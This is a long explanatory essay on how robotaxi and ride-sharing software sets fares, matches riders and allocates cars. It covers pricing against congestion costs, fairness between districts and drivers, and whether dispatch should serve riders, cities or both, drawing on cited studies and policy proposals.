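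Before the software had learned about its customers, personal fares earned slightly more than the flat discount but saved much less driving. Afterwards they did better on both, but riders were less satisfied than with the flat discount. In this model, riders' likelihood of returning depends on how much better the shared ride was than a private one, so the operator seems to have kept much of the gain from sharing. This is what one would expect when the software has learned the smallest discount each person will accept.

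Personal fares also bring back the problem of honesty. The simulated riders judge each day's offer on its merits, but a real rider might learn that refusing a few offers leads to better ones. For the $15 trip above, a rider in the lowest group who passed for someone in the highest would gain about $2.67 a ride.

### Setting prices and matches together

The right discount also depends on who else is booking and which cars are free. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore choose prices and matches together in *Joint pricing and matching for dynamic high-capacity ride-sharing considering passengers' choice uncertainty* (2026). Their software quotes each new rider a discount, then assigns cars after the riders have accepted or refused. To choose the discounts, it finds the best matches for each possible combination of answers and weights the results by their probability.

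The researchers estimated the chance of acceptance from a survey of people who faced a detour of up to 40%. For a discount d, written as a fraction, it is

−0.5017d² + 0.99d − 0.0544

By this formula, only 12% accept a 20% discount, and 32% accept half price. If a car is available and the pickup costs nothing, a $20 trip brings in an expected $1.98 at the 20% discount and $3.15 at half price. When cars are scarce, the operator does better with a smaller discount because it can fill them anyway.

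In simulations of Chengdu and Shanghai, the method raised revenue per vehicle by 5.2% on average and the service rate by a relative 8.2%, compared with the best single discount for everyone. Averaged over the eight scenarios, the service rate rose from about 13.9% to 14.9% of requests, counting people who declined the price as unserved. It fell slightly in Shanghai with 200 two-seat vehicles. With two-seat vehicles, the average distance that riders shared rose only from 4.79 to 4.93 kilometres, so the operator and the extra riders probably got most of the benefit, with little for other traffic.

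The profit-maximising rule of Shen and colleagues, which looked ahead to later matches on Chicago trips, can also adjust prices as the pool of waiting riders changes. In a simplified version of their model, the operator and rider split the saving from a better match equally. If willingness to pay is again spread evenly up to $1 a mile, and serving one more rider costs c dollars a mile, a fare of p dollars a mile gives an expected profit of (1 − p)(p − c), which is highest at p = (1 + c)/2. A match that cuts the cost from 70 to 50 cents therefore lowers the fare from 85 to 75 cents, and the operator keeps the other 10 cents. Riders who would pay between 50 and 75 cents stay away, although their fares would cover the cost of serving them.

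### Where the external cost goes

All these designs can work as intended and still leave out the people stuck in traffic behind the car, because efficiency in the examples so far means the best result for riders and the operator.

VCG can account for costs to other road users and remain truthful. Suppose the shared car for Fay and Gus also causes $2 of delay to other traffic, and that both would otherwise have stayed at home. The trip then costs $16 in total, so each pays 16 − 9 = $7. Two riders with values of $8 and $7 would no longer travel, because their combined value of $15 covers the $14 car but not the delay as well.

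The reports stay honest because the $2 doesn't depend on what anyone says. Iwase and colleagues use the same device in a proof, where they treat the system's own cost as an extra player who never travels. Their purpose is to balance the budget, but a city's estimate of traffic delay could take that player's place. The higher fares cover the $14 car if the operator keeps the $2, but leave the operator $2 short if the city collects it.

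The cost-sharing rules of Fielbaum and colleagues already have a place for it. They write the cost of a group G as

c(G) = Σ C(G,i) + C_O(G) + C_S(G)

where C(G,i) is the time and inconvenience of rider i, C_O is the operator's cost and C_S is the external cost. In the Amsterdam simulation they set C_S to zero.

Suppose instead that each minute of driving costs other people 50 cents. In the two-rider example with the 8-minute trip, the shared car then costs them $4, and two solo cars would cost them $7. If both shared and solo fares include this external cost, the first rider's saving under the proportional rule rises from $6.02 to $7.71, and the second rider's rises from $4.98 to $6.29. If the operator added the cost to shared fares alone, sharing would become less attractive, and the savings would fall to $3.83 and $3.17.

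In the other designs the term would go in different places:

| Design | What the software optimises now | Where the external cost would go |
|---|---|---|
| Iwase and colleagues, one rider at a time | Each rider's own time, in order of reported value | The choice of each rider's trip |
| Bujak and Kucharski, personal fares | Expected profit, plus the value of repeat custom | The cost per kilometre driven |
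| Chen and colleagues, joint pricing and matching | Fares minus the cost of driving to pickups | A new cost for every mile a match adds, including those with riders aboard |
| Shen and colleagues, joint pricing and matching | Long-run fares minus driving costs | The cost per mile |

The change is harder than it looks for the one-at-a-time mechanism, because the proof of truthfulness relies on giving each rider the fastest trip available. A version that also weighed miles would need a new proof. Adding the external cost to the base fare wouldn't change which trips the software chooses. Unless taxis carried the same charge, it would only make more shared trips fail the comparison with a taxi, so more riders would travel alone by car.

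The right amount also depends on the operator's existing markup. In the simplified Chicago model, a ride that costs the operator 50 cents a mile sells for 75. If the external cost is 25 cents a mile, that fare already equals the full cost to society, although the operator keeps the extra 25 cents as profit. Adding the external cost to the operator's costs would raise the fare to 87.5 cents and turn away riders the city would want to travel. If an operator sells rides at cost to win customers, its fare would need to rise by the full 25 cents.

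## Who waits longer: fairness between riders and districts

Even if every fare covered its external cost, some riders would wait much longer for a car than others. *HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) maps average waits for human-driven cars in 491 regions of Shenzhen and shows large differences between the business district and the suburbs. Researchers can use field tests to look for discrimination against individual riders, but a dispatch system can produce gaps between districts without any data on income or race.

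### Why quiet districts get fewer cars

Cars in a quiet district are further apart, so each pickup takes longer. Ghili and Kumar (2021), in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, write a driver's unpaid time per ride as

n/λ + t/n

where n is the number of drivers in the district, λ is the number of requests an hour, and t depends on the district's size. The driver spends n/λ waiting for a request and t/n driving to the pickup.

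Suppose a busy district has 40 requests an hour and a quiet one of the same size has 10, with t equal to one hour in both. If 25 drivers divide themselves in proportion to requests, 20 and 5, every driver waits 30 minutes for a request. But the drive to the pickup takes 3 minutes in the busy district and 12 in the quiet one, so a driver in the quiet district gains by leaving. Her departure leaves the remaining cars there farther apart, which lengthens their pickups. When three drivers are left, each would still gain by moving, and eventually the quiet district has no drivers.

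An operator that placed the 25 cars itself could provide more rides. By the same formula, which ignores ride time, putting all 25 cars in the busy district gives 37.6 rides an hour. The best split, with 18 cars in the busy district and 7 in the quiet one, gives 43.9 and serves 89% of requests in the busy district and 83% in the quiet one. Ghili and Kumar prove more generally that a company that could place its drivers would choose some inequality between districts, but less than the drivers' own choices produce. A robotaxi fleet may therefore serve quiet districts better than human drivers do, even if the operator cares only about profit.

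Small fleets neglect quiet districts more than large fleets do, because their cars are further apart everywhere. Ghili and Kumar tested this on Uber, Lyft and Via rides in New York from July 2017 to December 2019. Most people who ride into a district also leave it, so if a company takes far fewer people out than it brings in, its cars are probably hard to get there. Quieter districts had fewer outgoing rides for each incoming one, and the gap between quiet and busy districts was larger for the smaller companies. They estimate that a company needs 3.3 to 3.6 million rides a month in New York to avoid neglecting the outer districts. That figure is for human drivers, but Waymo gave only about 1.5 million rides in all of California in its busiest month.

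Long empty returns also make some riders wait longer. Suppose a car can spend the next 40 minutes on a $22 ride to the edge of the city and an empty drive back, or on three central rides at $10 each. Software that maximises revenue will choose the central rides whenever there are enough of them, so the person going to the edge will wait.

Demand forecasts can then make a small gap larger. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System* that the parts of New York with more residents in poverty tend to have fewer ride-hailing requests. When forecasts are low, the dispatching system sends fewer idle cars, so waits get longer, some residents stop requesting rides, and the next forecast is lower still. This can happen even if every forecast is accurate. If poor service put off a tenth of a district's regular riders each month, 100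 riders would shrink to 28 within a year.

### Two districts and four standards

People who agree that a dispatcher should be fair may still disagree about where to send the cars. Take a fleet of 12 cars at rush hour, with these invented figures:

| | Centre | Outskirts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour | 40 | 10 |
| Rides one car can give in an hour | 4 | 2 |
| Wait for a rider who gets a car | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
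| Wait for a rider who has to take the bus | 14 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Empty miles per ride | 1 | 5 |

Serving everyone would take ten cars in the centre and five in the outskirts, so the fleet is three short. Let λᵢ be the number of requests an hour in district i, sᵢ its service rate, and wᵢ its average wait, including the riders who take the bus. Four common standards are:

- **Lowest total wait:** minimise Σ λᵢ·wᵢ.
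- **Best outcome for the worst-off:** minimise the largest wᵢ.
- **Equal service rates:** require s₁ = s₂, and make that rate as high as the fleet allows.
- **Guaranteed minimum:** minimise Σ λᵢ·wᵢ, but only among plans in which every wᵢ is at most T. Here T is 16 minutes.

Each standard leads to a different split of the 12 cars:

| Standard | Cars (centre, outskirts) | Service rates | Average waits in minutes | Total wait in minutes | Rides | Empty miles |
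|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total wait | 10, 2 | 100%, 40% | 4, 19 | 350 | 44 | 60 |
| Guaranteed minimum | 9, 3 | 90%, 60% | 5, 16 | 360 | 42 | 66 |
| Equal service rates | 8, 4 | 80%, 80% | 6, 13 | 370 | 40 | 72 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | 7, 5 | 70%, 100% | 7, 10 | 380 | 38 | 78 |

Moving a car from the centre to the outskirts adds 40 minutes to the total wait of riders in the centre and cuts 30 minutes from the total in the outskirts. An engineer might try to correct for this by giving the outskirts a higher weight in the objective, as Guo and colleagues do for disadvantaged areas. In this example, the software sends two cars to the outskirts if the weight is below 4/3 and five if it is above. No weight reliably sends three or four, so an operator that wanted either number would need to add a constraint.

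The total also depends on whose waits the software counts. If it counts only riders who get a car, the average wait falls from 4.5 minutes with the 10–2 split to 4.0 minutes when no cars go to the outskirts. An operator that reports the average wait for completed rides can improve that average by sending no cars to a district.

None of the four standards requires equal waits. With seven cars in the centre and five in the outskirts, the waits are 7 and 10 minutes, and a sixth car in the outskirts would have nobody to serve. Equalising the waits would require parking three of the centre's cars, which would raise its wait to 10 minutes and help nobody. A measure of the spread in waits between districts would count this as an improvement, so a city that uses one should also look at the waits themselves.

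Jiang and colleagues object to equal waits because supply and demand differ between places. Their benchmark lets a district's expected wait rise in proportion to its passengers per driver:

W₁ / (P₁/D₁) = W₂ / (P₂/D₂)

W is the expected wait, P the usual number of passengers, and D the number of drivers who prefer to work in the district. (An adjustable factor for each district is left out here.) If the suburbs have twice as many passengers per driver as the centre, a wait twice as long counts as fair. This is a reasonable concession to drivers who don't want to work far from home, but it suits robotaxis badly because they have no preferences about where to work. If D counted the cars that the operator stations in each district, the operator could make a long wait count as fair by taking cars away from a district.

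### Fairness between drivers

Some earlier work on fair dispatch was about drivers' pay. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated identical drivers who all worked a 40-hour week in a city where the nearest car gets each request. Some earned far more than others because their rides happened to end near the next request. The Gini coefficient of their incomes (0 means everyone earns the same) reached 0.45 with many cars and little demand, and fell to about 0.01 with high demand. Sending the lowest-earning driver nearby instead of the nearest one narrowed the gap without lowering average income. When most riders were travelling outwards, it raised the average, because it gave work to drivers stranded on the outskirts.

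Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing*, proposed a method with guarantees for both revenue and fairness. It first finds the prices and car movements that bring in the most revenue. It then divides the money so that any two drivers in the same place at the same time can expect the same net income from then on. In simulations based on DiDi's records from Chengdu, this removed income differences of 11% to 24% of the average without any loss of revenue, because the method changes only who gets paid, not where the cars go. Riders who make the same trip at the same time also get the same price. But the guarantee doesn't cover fairness between riders in different districts, so it would allow a plan that left one district with hardly any cars.

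### Delay on the road

In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (July 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues examine how self-driving fleets delay riders after a trip has started. They sampled trips from taxi records in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco and simulated fleets on each city's road map. For each trip, they calculated the slowdown, its travel time divided by the time it would take on empty roads.

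Longer trips may have a higher or lower slowdown than short ones for reasons that have nothing to do with place, so the researchers compared trips of similar length:

rᵢ = σᵢ − average slowdown of trips of similar length

Here σᵢ is the slowdown of trip i. If trips of a certain length take 2.5 times their empty-road time on average and one of them takes 3.1 times, that trip's r is 0.6. The researchers averaged r over the trips that start in each taxi zone, then used the standard deviation of these averages to measure spatial inequity.

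Inequity grew with traffic in all three cities, and it was consistently larger when trips were grouped by where they started than by where they ended. Under GLC, a recent method for coordinating fleets, the average slowdown in Manhattan's worst-served zone was 2.44 times that in the best-served one.

The researchers' own method, SPARE, reviews the fleet at regular intervals, picks the cars that have lost the most time, and sends them around junctions where cars have recently queued. In Manhattan it cut the ratio between the worst and best zones to 1.99. These are the results with one car for every junction on the map:

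| City | Travel time above empty-road time, GLC | The same, SPARE | Spatial inequity by origin, GLC | The same, SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 257% | 181% | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Chicago | 1,463% | 1,436% | 4.54 | 4.16 |
| San Francisco | 310% | 303% | 1.23 | 1.20 |

Compared with GLC, SPARE therefore improved fairness without increasing total delay, though outside Manhattan it improved neither by much. In Chicago, another method had lower inequity than SPARE, at 3.83, but higher total delay, so fairness still had to be traded against delay.

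SPARE's success in Manhattan probably had little to do with helping the most delayed cars first. It did almost as well there when it chose at random among the delayed cars. Another method, which gave late cars priority at junctions but left them on the same congested routes, did worse than GLC on both total delay and inequity. In Chicago, however, choosing the most delayed cars did reduce total delay.

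The traffic in these tests was extreme because every trip began at the same moment. The average trip in Chicago took 17 times as long as it would have on empty roads, so the sizes of the gaps aren't forecasts for a real fleet. The study also leaves out riders' incomes and the wait for a car.

### A guaranteed minimum for commuters

In *Justice-informed Planning of Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems under Operational Constraints* (May 2026), Ganassoli, Mazzeo and colleagues studied a version of the guaranteed minimum. They planned commutes within Manhattan for about 446,000 people a day, using up to 24,000 robotaxis along with the subway, cycling and walking. People in each of 39 regions had a limited daily travel budget, and the plan could not exceed the capacity of the roads or the subway.

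The researchers treat 20 minutes as a sufficient commute. Because some commutes can't meet that limit, they penalise the excess instead of forbidding it:

ε = max(0, average travel time − 20)

The researchers square ε, the time over the limit, for each pair of home and workplace and average the squares over commuters, first within regions and then across the city. A commute 10 minutes over the limit counts as much as four that are 5 minutes over. Some trips can still be slow when the average for their pair is not, since people with the same commute may take different routes. The researchers suggest that these commuters could take turns on the slower routes.

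| Plan | Average commute in minutes | Insufficiency in minutes squared |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average time | 14.26 | 8.51 |
| Lowest insufficiency | 14.63 | 6.69 |
| Lowest insufficiency, all transport free | 12.35 | 0.34 |

The fairer plan cut insufficiency by 21%, from 8.51 to 6.69, and made the average commute 22 seconds longer. That cut is equivalent to every commuter going from 2.9 minutes over the limit to 2.6 minutes over. Most of the remaining shortfall was at the edges of Manhattan.

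Making only the subway free reduced insufficiency to 0.66, a far larger improvement than changing the objective did. In the model, many people with long commutes couldn't afford the shorter ones available. A fair dispatch objective can't do much for a rider who can't pay the fare. The model also excludes commutes from the other boroughs, where a 20-minute limit would be much harder to meet.

### The case against equal service rates

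Compared with minimising total wait, equalising service rates in the two-district example provides four fewer rides an hour and adds 12 empty miles, an increase of a fifth. The extra driving delays other traffic, including buses that people in the outskirts may use. An operator short of cars could reasonably say that equalising service rates wastes cars.

The loss can also compound. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) describes the "wild goose chase", in which drivers spend their time driving to distant pickups. A car with 3-minute pickups and 10-minute rides can complete 4.6 rides an hour, but only 2.4 if its pickups take 15 minutes. Fewer cars are then free at any moment, so the nearest one is likely to be even further from the next rider.

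Waymo's empty miles in California suggest the concern is real. Abdelhalim infers from earlier research that robotaxi companies need to balance expanding their service areas with pooling to reduce empty miles.

This is a good argument against strictly equal rates, but a weaker one against a guaranteed minimum. The 16-minute guarantee in the example loses two rides and adds six empty miles an hour, half as many of each as equal rates would. The shortage is also partly the operator's choice, because three more cars would serve everyone in both districts. Those cars would cost money and might stand idle for the rest of the day, but the operator can't settle who should pay for them by saying that cars are scarce.

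Counting rides also treats every ride as equally useful. A car in the outskirts gives half as many rides, but each one saves the rider 15 minutes compared with the bus, while a ride in the centre saves 10. If the bus wait in the outskirts were 35 minutes instead of 25, each car there would save riders 50 minutes an hour, compared with 40 in the centre. Minimising the total wait would then also require five cars in the outskirts, so efficiency and fairness would no longer conflict.

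Some researchers reply that fairness needn't reduce efficiency. Guo and colleagues simulated 2,000 cars in Manhattan and compared a standard demand forecast with one that accounts for race and poverty and penalises uneven errors. The best version reduced the standard deviation of waits across zones from 22.5 to 21.1 seconds. The average wait fell from 89.8 to 89.4 seconds, and empty miles fell slightly. Jiang and colleagues report that in both Shenzhen and New York, their method reduced inequality between regions by about 5% and improved efficiency by about 2% compared with the best rival methods.

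These gains are welcome but small, and they are possible only because the older methods were inefficient. Once a dispatcher has minimised the total wait, no fairer plan can reduce it further. Ganassoli and colleagues compared two fully optimised plans, and theirs is the only study here in which fairness clearly reduced efficiency, though only slightly. Even with perfect knowledge of demand, the simulation by Guo and colleagues still had a standard deviation of 22.1 seconds, so better forecasts alone are unlikely to close the gap. Both studies cover only Manhattan, where even quiet districts are fairly busy. The objection is strongest in thinly populated suburbs, and neither study provides much evidence of how far fairness would reduce efficiency there.

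Serving a quiet district may also increase ridership there. Ghili and Kumar recommend that ride-hailing companies pay drivers a bonus for working in outlying areas and treat part of it as an investment, since each extra driver shortens pickups and makes the area more attractive to other drivers. A robotaxi operator could make a similar investment by stationing cars there at a loss until more people use them. An operator that doubts ridership will grow probably won't try this without an outside incentive, such as a penalty for poor regional service.

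## The arguments for serving the rider, the city, or the rider within public limits

A penalty for poor service in the outskirts assumes that a city may overrule an operator about where its cars go. People disagree about whether it should, and there are four main positions:

- The dispatch system should act as the rider's agent, because the rider pays for the trip and depends on the car. Protecting everyone else is the law's job.
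- The system should minimise the cost to the whole city, because a minute lost on a bus matters as much as a minute lost in a robotaxi.
- The system should serve the rider, while the city charges for external costs and forbids the worst harms. The operator knows more about riders and cars, and the city knows more about the effects on everyone else.
- Operators should compete for riders, who can leave a company that treats them badly, while regulation deals with external costs.

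Few people argue in print that a dispatching AI should serve the rider, but software is commonly designed that way. The reward that Bao and colleagues used to train their policy counts only riders' time. Researchers who calculate the best traffic pattern for everyone, such as Coppola and colleagues, use city control as a benchmark but don't necessarily recommend it. NACTO favours public prices and limits, and wants cities to have the power to set them. Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* (Southern California Law Review, 2026) combines public prices with competition. Truslow and Higgins's *Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits* (Eno Center for Transportation, 2026) argues that robotaxis and human drivers should compete on the same platform.

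### Loyalty to the rider

The case for serving the rider rests on trust. Smith and Wansley argue that people will give up their cars only if they trust a robotaxi to take them almost anywhere, at any hour, for a low and predictable fare. A private car never takes its owner on a longer route to benefit other people, and a robotaxi that did so would be a poorer substitute.

But the people the trip delays never agreed to it, and the rider can't consent for them. On the crowded road described earlier, one more car delays other drivers by a total of ten minutes, and they get no share of the fare.

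A defender of loyalty to the rider might answer that private drivers do the same, that nobody expects a navigation app to choose a slower road for other people's benefit, and that if driving harms others, the city should charge all drivers for it. This is fair, but it works only in a city that has such a charge, and it amounts to accepting prices set by the city.

Loyalty to the rider also has a practical limit, because a fleet has many riders. The car nearest Ana may be the only one close to Ben. A dispatcher can't act as the agent of both, so it has to weigh one rider's wait against the other's. Loyalty to one person would require separate software, such as the personal AI agents that Smith and Wansley think might one day find rides and negotiate the price. Such an agent would be little use in a city with only one operator.

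### Control by the city

In the earlier two-road example, sending all 200 fleet cars down the slower road adds a total of 200 minutes to their riders' trips and saves other drivers 1,600 minutes. On those numbers alone, city control is hard to reject.

The riders haven't agreed to this either. The app could tell them about the slower route and lower the fare in return, but they could still switch to private cars, which become more attractive the more the fleet speeds up other traffic. With the fleet on the other road, the main road takes 18 minutes instead of 20, while the robotaxi takes 21. A rider who switches to a private car saves three minutes. If all 200 riders switch, the main road takes 20 minutes again and the city has gained nothing.

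Privacy is another difficulty, because a city that directs cars needs to know where people are going. NACTO asks for trip records without personal details, but a trip from a particular house to a clinic may identify the rider anyway. The cars' cameras also record people who never ordered a ride. Smith and Wansley point out that if a councillor proposed that the police build such a camera network, there would at least be a public debate, but robotaxis could bring the same loss of privacy without one.

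A city may also fail to act for everyone. About 92% of American households have a vehicle, so a council has a reason to burden robotaxis and spare private cars. Companies can influence governments too. When some places cracked down on Uber and Lyft, the companies encouraged customers to lobby state representatives, and in many states they bypassed the cities by getting new rules from the legislature.

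The history of taxis supports neither side completely. Many cities limited the number of taxis and fixed their fares, partly so that busy districts would subsidise quiet ones. Smith and Wansley say that these rules left taxi companies little incentive to innovate, and that drivers in Manhattan still refused trips to Brooklyn. But fares rose and service got worse in many American cities that deregulated taxis between the 1960s and 1980s, and most of the large ones brought regulation back.

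### When prices and commands give the same dispatch

Let V be what a dispatch plan is worth to riders, C what it costs to run, and E its external cost. A city in full control would choose the plan with the highest

V − C − E

A system that served riders at cost and paid a public charge P would choose the plan with the highest

V − C − P

If P equals E for every plan, both choose the same plan. They also do so if the charge is wrong by the same amount for every plan, because only the differences between plans affect the choice.

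In the earlier example, two riders leave the same station and need 12 miles of driving in solo cars or 7.5 in a shared one. The costs below include driving and the riders' delay, and each mile costs other people 50 cents.

| What the dispatcher minimises | Two solo cars | One shared car | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the whole city | $13.20 | $12.25 | Shared |
| Cost to riders, with no charge | $7.20 | $8.50 | Solo |
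| Cost to riders, with a charge of 50 cents a mile | $13.20 | $12.25 | Shared |
| Cost to riders, with a charge of 20 cents a mile | $9.60 | $10.00 | Solo |

Charges can also solve the problem of riders leaving the fleet to drive themselves. In the example with two roads, suppose every car on the main road pays a toll worth 5.5 minutes. Drivers then switch roads until 550 cars remain on the main road. The trip there takes 15.5 minutes, and the toll makes it equivalent to 21, the same as the other road. This split gives the lowest total travel time without anyone assigning cars to roads. Since private drivers pay the toll too, a robotaxi rider gains nothing by switching to a private car.

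Researchers have extended this result to whole transport networks. *On the Interaction between Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Public Transportation Systems* (2018) proves that if an authority sets the right toll for each road and the right fare for each public transport link, the best outcome for society is an equilibrium among self-interested travellers and operators. *Shared value economics* (2020) describes a related model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz, in which riders form carpools and a regulator that owns the roads sets the tolls. Self-driving cars simplify the matching, because riders need to find each other but not a driver.

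### When the two separate

A correct road charge doesn't make a profit-seeking operator serve the city. Two solo cars bring in $8 more in fares than the shared one, so the operator would still send them at a charge of 50 cents a mile. The equivalence holds for a dispatcher that serves riders, so it also requires something, such as competition or fare regulation, that keeps the operator's aim close to the riders'.

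A charge can also be too high for a large fleet. Without a toll, an operator that ran all 1,000 cars in the two-road example would put 550 on the main road, because it would bear all the delay itself. If it paid the 5.5-minute toll, it would put only 275 there, and total travel time would rise from 17,975 to 18,731 minutes. The charge should cover only the delay a fleet causes to others.

Failing to charge other vehicles causes a similar problem. An average robotaxi trip in California takes 6.3 miles of driving, compared with 3.4 for the same trip in a private car. If each mile has an external cost of 50 cents, the robotaxi trip's external cost is $3.15 and the private car's is $1.70. Suppose the city charges robotaxis $3.15 and private cars nothing. Someone who would pay up to $2 extra to take a robotaxi rather than drive will now drive, although the robotaxi's external cost is only $1.45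 higher.

The best charge is $1.45 for a robotaxi rider who would otherwise drive and $3.15 for one who would otherwise take a bus that runs anyway. If half the riders deterred by the charge would drive and half would take the bus, the best single charge is $2.30. A city therefore needs to know how its robotaxi riders would otherwise travel before it can set the charge.

For some plans, no prices will work. *Efficient Carpooling and Toll Pricing for Autonomous Transportation* (Amin, Jaillet and Wu, 2021) studies a market in which riders pay for pooled trips and tolls. It shows that suitable prices exist if and only if an optimisation problem has a best solution in whole numbers.

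Suppose any two of Nora, Omar and Pia would gain $6 in total by sharing a car, but the car can't take all three. If Nora and Omar share and keep $3 each, Pia can offer Nora $4 to ride with her instead. Omar can then offer Pia more than the $2 she has kept, and so on. To stop this, every pair would need at least $6 between them, which requires $9 in all, but sharing creates only $6. The mathematical optimum would assign half a shared ride to each of the three pairs, which is impossible. A city in control could end the bargaining by choosing a pair.

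Prices also give more weight to people with more money. Suppose an available car could save one rider 5 minutes or another rider 20. The first would pay $1 for each minute saved, and the second, who is much poorer, would pay 20 cents. A dispatcher guided by prices would serve the first rider, because that rider's time savings are valued at $5 and the second's at $4. A city that values everyone's minutes equally would serve the second.

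Smith and Wansley suggest giving households back the revenue from charges. If three residents drive 20, 10 and no miles at 50 cents a mile, the city collects $15 and can give each of them $5. The first loses $5 overall, the second breaks even and the third gains $5. Poor residents who drive little gain money, but a poor resident with a long commute and no bus still loses money.

Some harms are too hard to measure for a charge to work. NACTO's *Principles for Autonomous Vehicles on City Streets* (2024) cites testimony from San Francisco's fire chief that driverless cars interfered with emergencies at least 55 times between January and August 2023. The harm from blocking an ambulance depends on who is waiting for it, so a rule that keeps cars away from emergencies makes more sense than a fee. For similar reasons, Smith and Wansley would restrict companies' use of camera data rather than tax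 it.

### The plan in *Regulating Robotaxis*

Smith and Wansley think that robotaxis could be better for society than private cars, but that a few companies might come to control much of the transport system. They also see a political opportunity. Governments can regulate a few fleets more easily than millions of car owners, but regulating the fleets will get harder as robotaxis become popular.

Ideally, they would charge every form of travel for its external costs. If that isn't possible, they would charge all motor vehicles, then all fleets, then all automated vehicles, and robotaxis alone only as a last resort. This order limits the risk of pushing riders into private cars. They doubt that Americans would accept devices that track every mile to set a variable charge, so they prefer congestion charges in city centres, tolls at bottlenecks and market prices for parking. These are easier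 to introduce but less exact. A fleet may pay the same fee for two dispatch plans that cross the same boundary, even if one involves twice as much driving inside it.

To encourage competition, they would let any company that meets safety standards run as many cars as it likes. Subscribers could cancel at any time and get a refund for the unused part of their subscription. Dominant operators might also have to let other apps sell their rides.

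Competition may still fail, so Smith and Wansley also propose rules on fares. A company's software might infer from a rider's habits that she no longer has a car, and charge her more. Under their plan, everyone who requests the same trip in the same conditions would pay the same fare, and companies would report every fare to a regulator. They concede that open fares could help companies collude, and that an operator could raise prices for a whole neighbourhood instead of one person. The reports would also add to the trip data held by a public body, which is hard to reconcile with their concern about surveillance.

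If fares rose too far, the regulator could threaten to set them. Smith and Wansley treat full utility regulation as a last resort because, like public ownership, it would reduce competition and innovation. They make an exception for emergencies. During an evacuation, officials could take temporary control of the fleets, rides would be free, and the state would reimburse the companies. Hardly anyone disputes the goal of city control in that case.

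### NACTO's position

NACTO represents about 100 cities and transit agencies, and its main concern is what happens on their streets. In its 2024 principles, it calls for high safety standards, a strong role for cities, and equitable, affordable and accessible service. It expects profit-seeking fleets to neglect poor and disabled people unless required to serve them, and to add traffic by driving empty or carrying one passenger at a time. In its 2026 guide, it tells cities to work out how robotaxis fit into their goals, "not the other way around".

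This requires powers that many cities lack. NACTO wants them to be able to set conditions on fares and access, keep cars out of certain areas during emergencies and events, and obtain trip data. It also wants fees that cover the cost of managing the fleets. San Diego transport officials similarly called for local control in November, as Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*. But the US transport secretary asked Congress in July for a pilot programme that could override state laws, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

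NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) says that robotaxis could help people whom existing transport serves badly, such as blind and trans travellers, if companies and governments work together.

NACTO's *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism* (second edition, 2019) suggests charging one rate for a car with a passenger and another for an empty one, and spending the revenue on public transport, walking and cycling. It warns that a fee based on the fare does little to discourage empty driving, because an empty car earns no fare. Smith and Wansley, by contrast, praise San Francisco's percentage tax on fares because the tax should rise with distance and demand. NACTO has the better argument, since nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider.

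The *Blueprint* also shows how hard it is to choose a fair price. It cites an estimate that a flat $3 fee in New York would cut ride-hailing mileage by only 3% to 4%, and that a meaningful cut would take a fee of $10 or more a trip. Ride-hailing passengers tend to be better off, so a fee high enough to change their behaviour may exclude poorer riders altogether.

NACTO's goals can conflict, because citywide service sends cars to quiet districts and so adds to the empty miles NACTO wants to reduce. Smith and Wansley would avoid part of this conflict by subsidising poor riders directly. They think the case for subsidising outlying districts is weak, because cheap long trips encourage sprawl. But a subsidy does little for a rider with no cars nearby, so a city might need both rider subsidies and citywide service.

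### Competition between operators

Competition alone does not address external costs. A company that charged its riders for the delay they cause others would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Smith and Wansley accept that open entry will add traffic and pollution, and rely on public charges to limit them.

It may also make those charges more important. In the one-road example, an operator with half the traffic takes account of 25 of the 30 minutes that each trip adds. If five companies, each with a tenth of the traffic, replace that operator, each takes account of only 21 minutes, so the charge needed to cover the rest rises from 5 minutes' worth to 9.

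Riders may not keep the benefits of competition for long. Large fleets have shorter pickups and can spread their fixed costs over more trips, so new companies have a hard time catching up. Smith and Wansley note that Uber and Lyft have split the American market about three to one and have steadily raised their fares.

Truslow and Higgins propose networks in which robotaxis serve the steady demand and human drivers cover busy periods and outages. They expect lower fares, fewer empty miles and more choice for riders. The argument about busy periods is persuasive, because a robotaxi that is useful only at rush hour is expensive to own. The effect on fares depends on who sets them. If one platform prices both kinds of ride, riders who choose between them are still buying from the same company.

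### A vote, a regulator or a contract

Every position except pure loyalty to the rider requires someone to decide how much an external cost matters. Suppose five residents would set the charge for that cost at 0, 10, 20, 80 and 140 cents a mile, and each prefers the option closest to their own figure. In a majority vote, 20 cents beats every alternative. Exaggerating doesn't help, since the resident who wants 140 cents could ask for 500 without changing the result. But the vote doesn't account for how strongly people are affected. The average of the five figures is 50 cents, and the two residents who want a high charge may live on the street with the worst traffic.

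A vote on several aims at once may have no clear winner. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three dispatch plans:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders in the centre | Short waits | Less traffic | More cars in the outskirts |
| Residents of busy streets | Less traffic | More cars in the outskirts | Short waits |
| Residents of the outskirts | More cars in the outskirts | Short waits | Less traffic |

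Of three groups, two prefer short waits to less traffic, two prefer less traffic to more cars in the outskirts, and two prefer more cars in the outskirts to short waits. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the result.

The timing of a vote can also affect its result. NACTO reports that support for Stockholm's congestion charge was about 40% in the years before it began, fell to about 30% just before, and rose to about 70% once people had seen the effects. Voting after a trial may therefore give a better idea of what residents want than voting before one, but it won't stop a majority from putting the cost on a minority. The tax on ride-hailing trips that San Francisco's voters approved in 2019, for example, doesn't apply to private cars.

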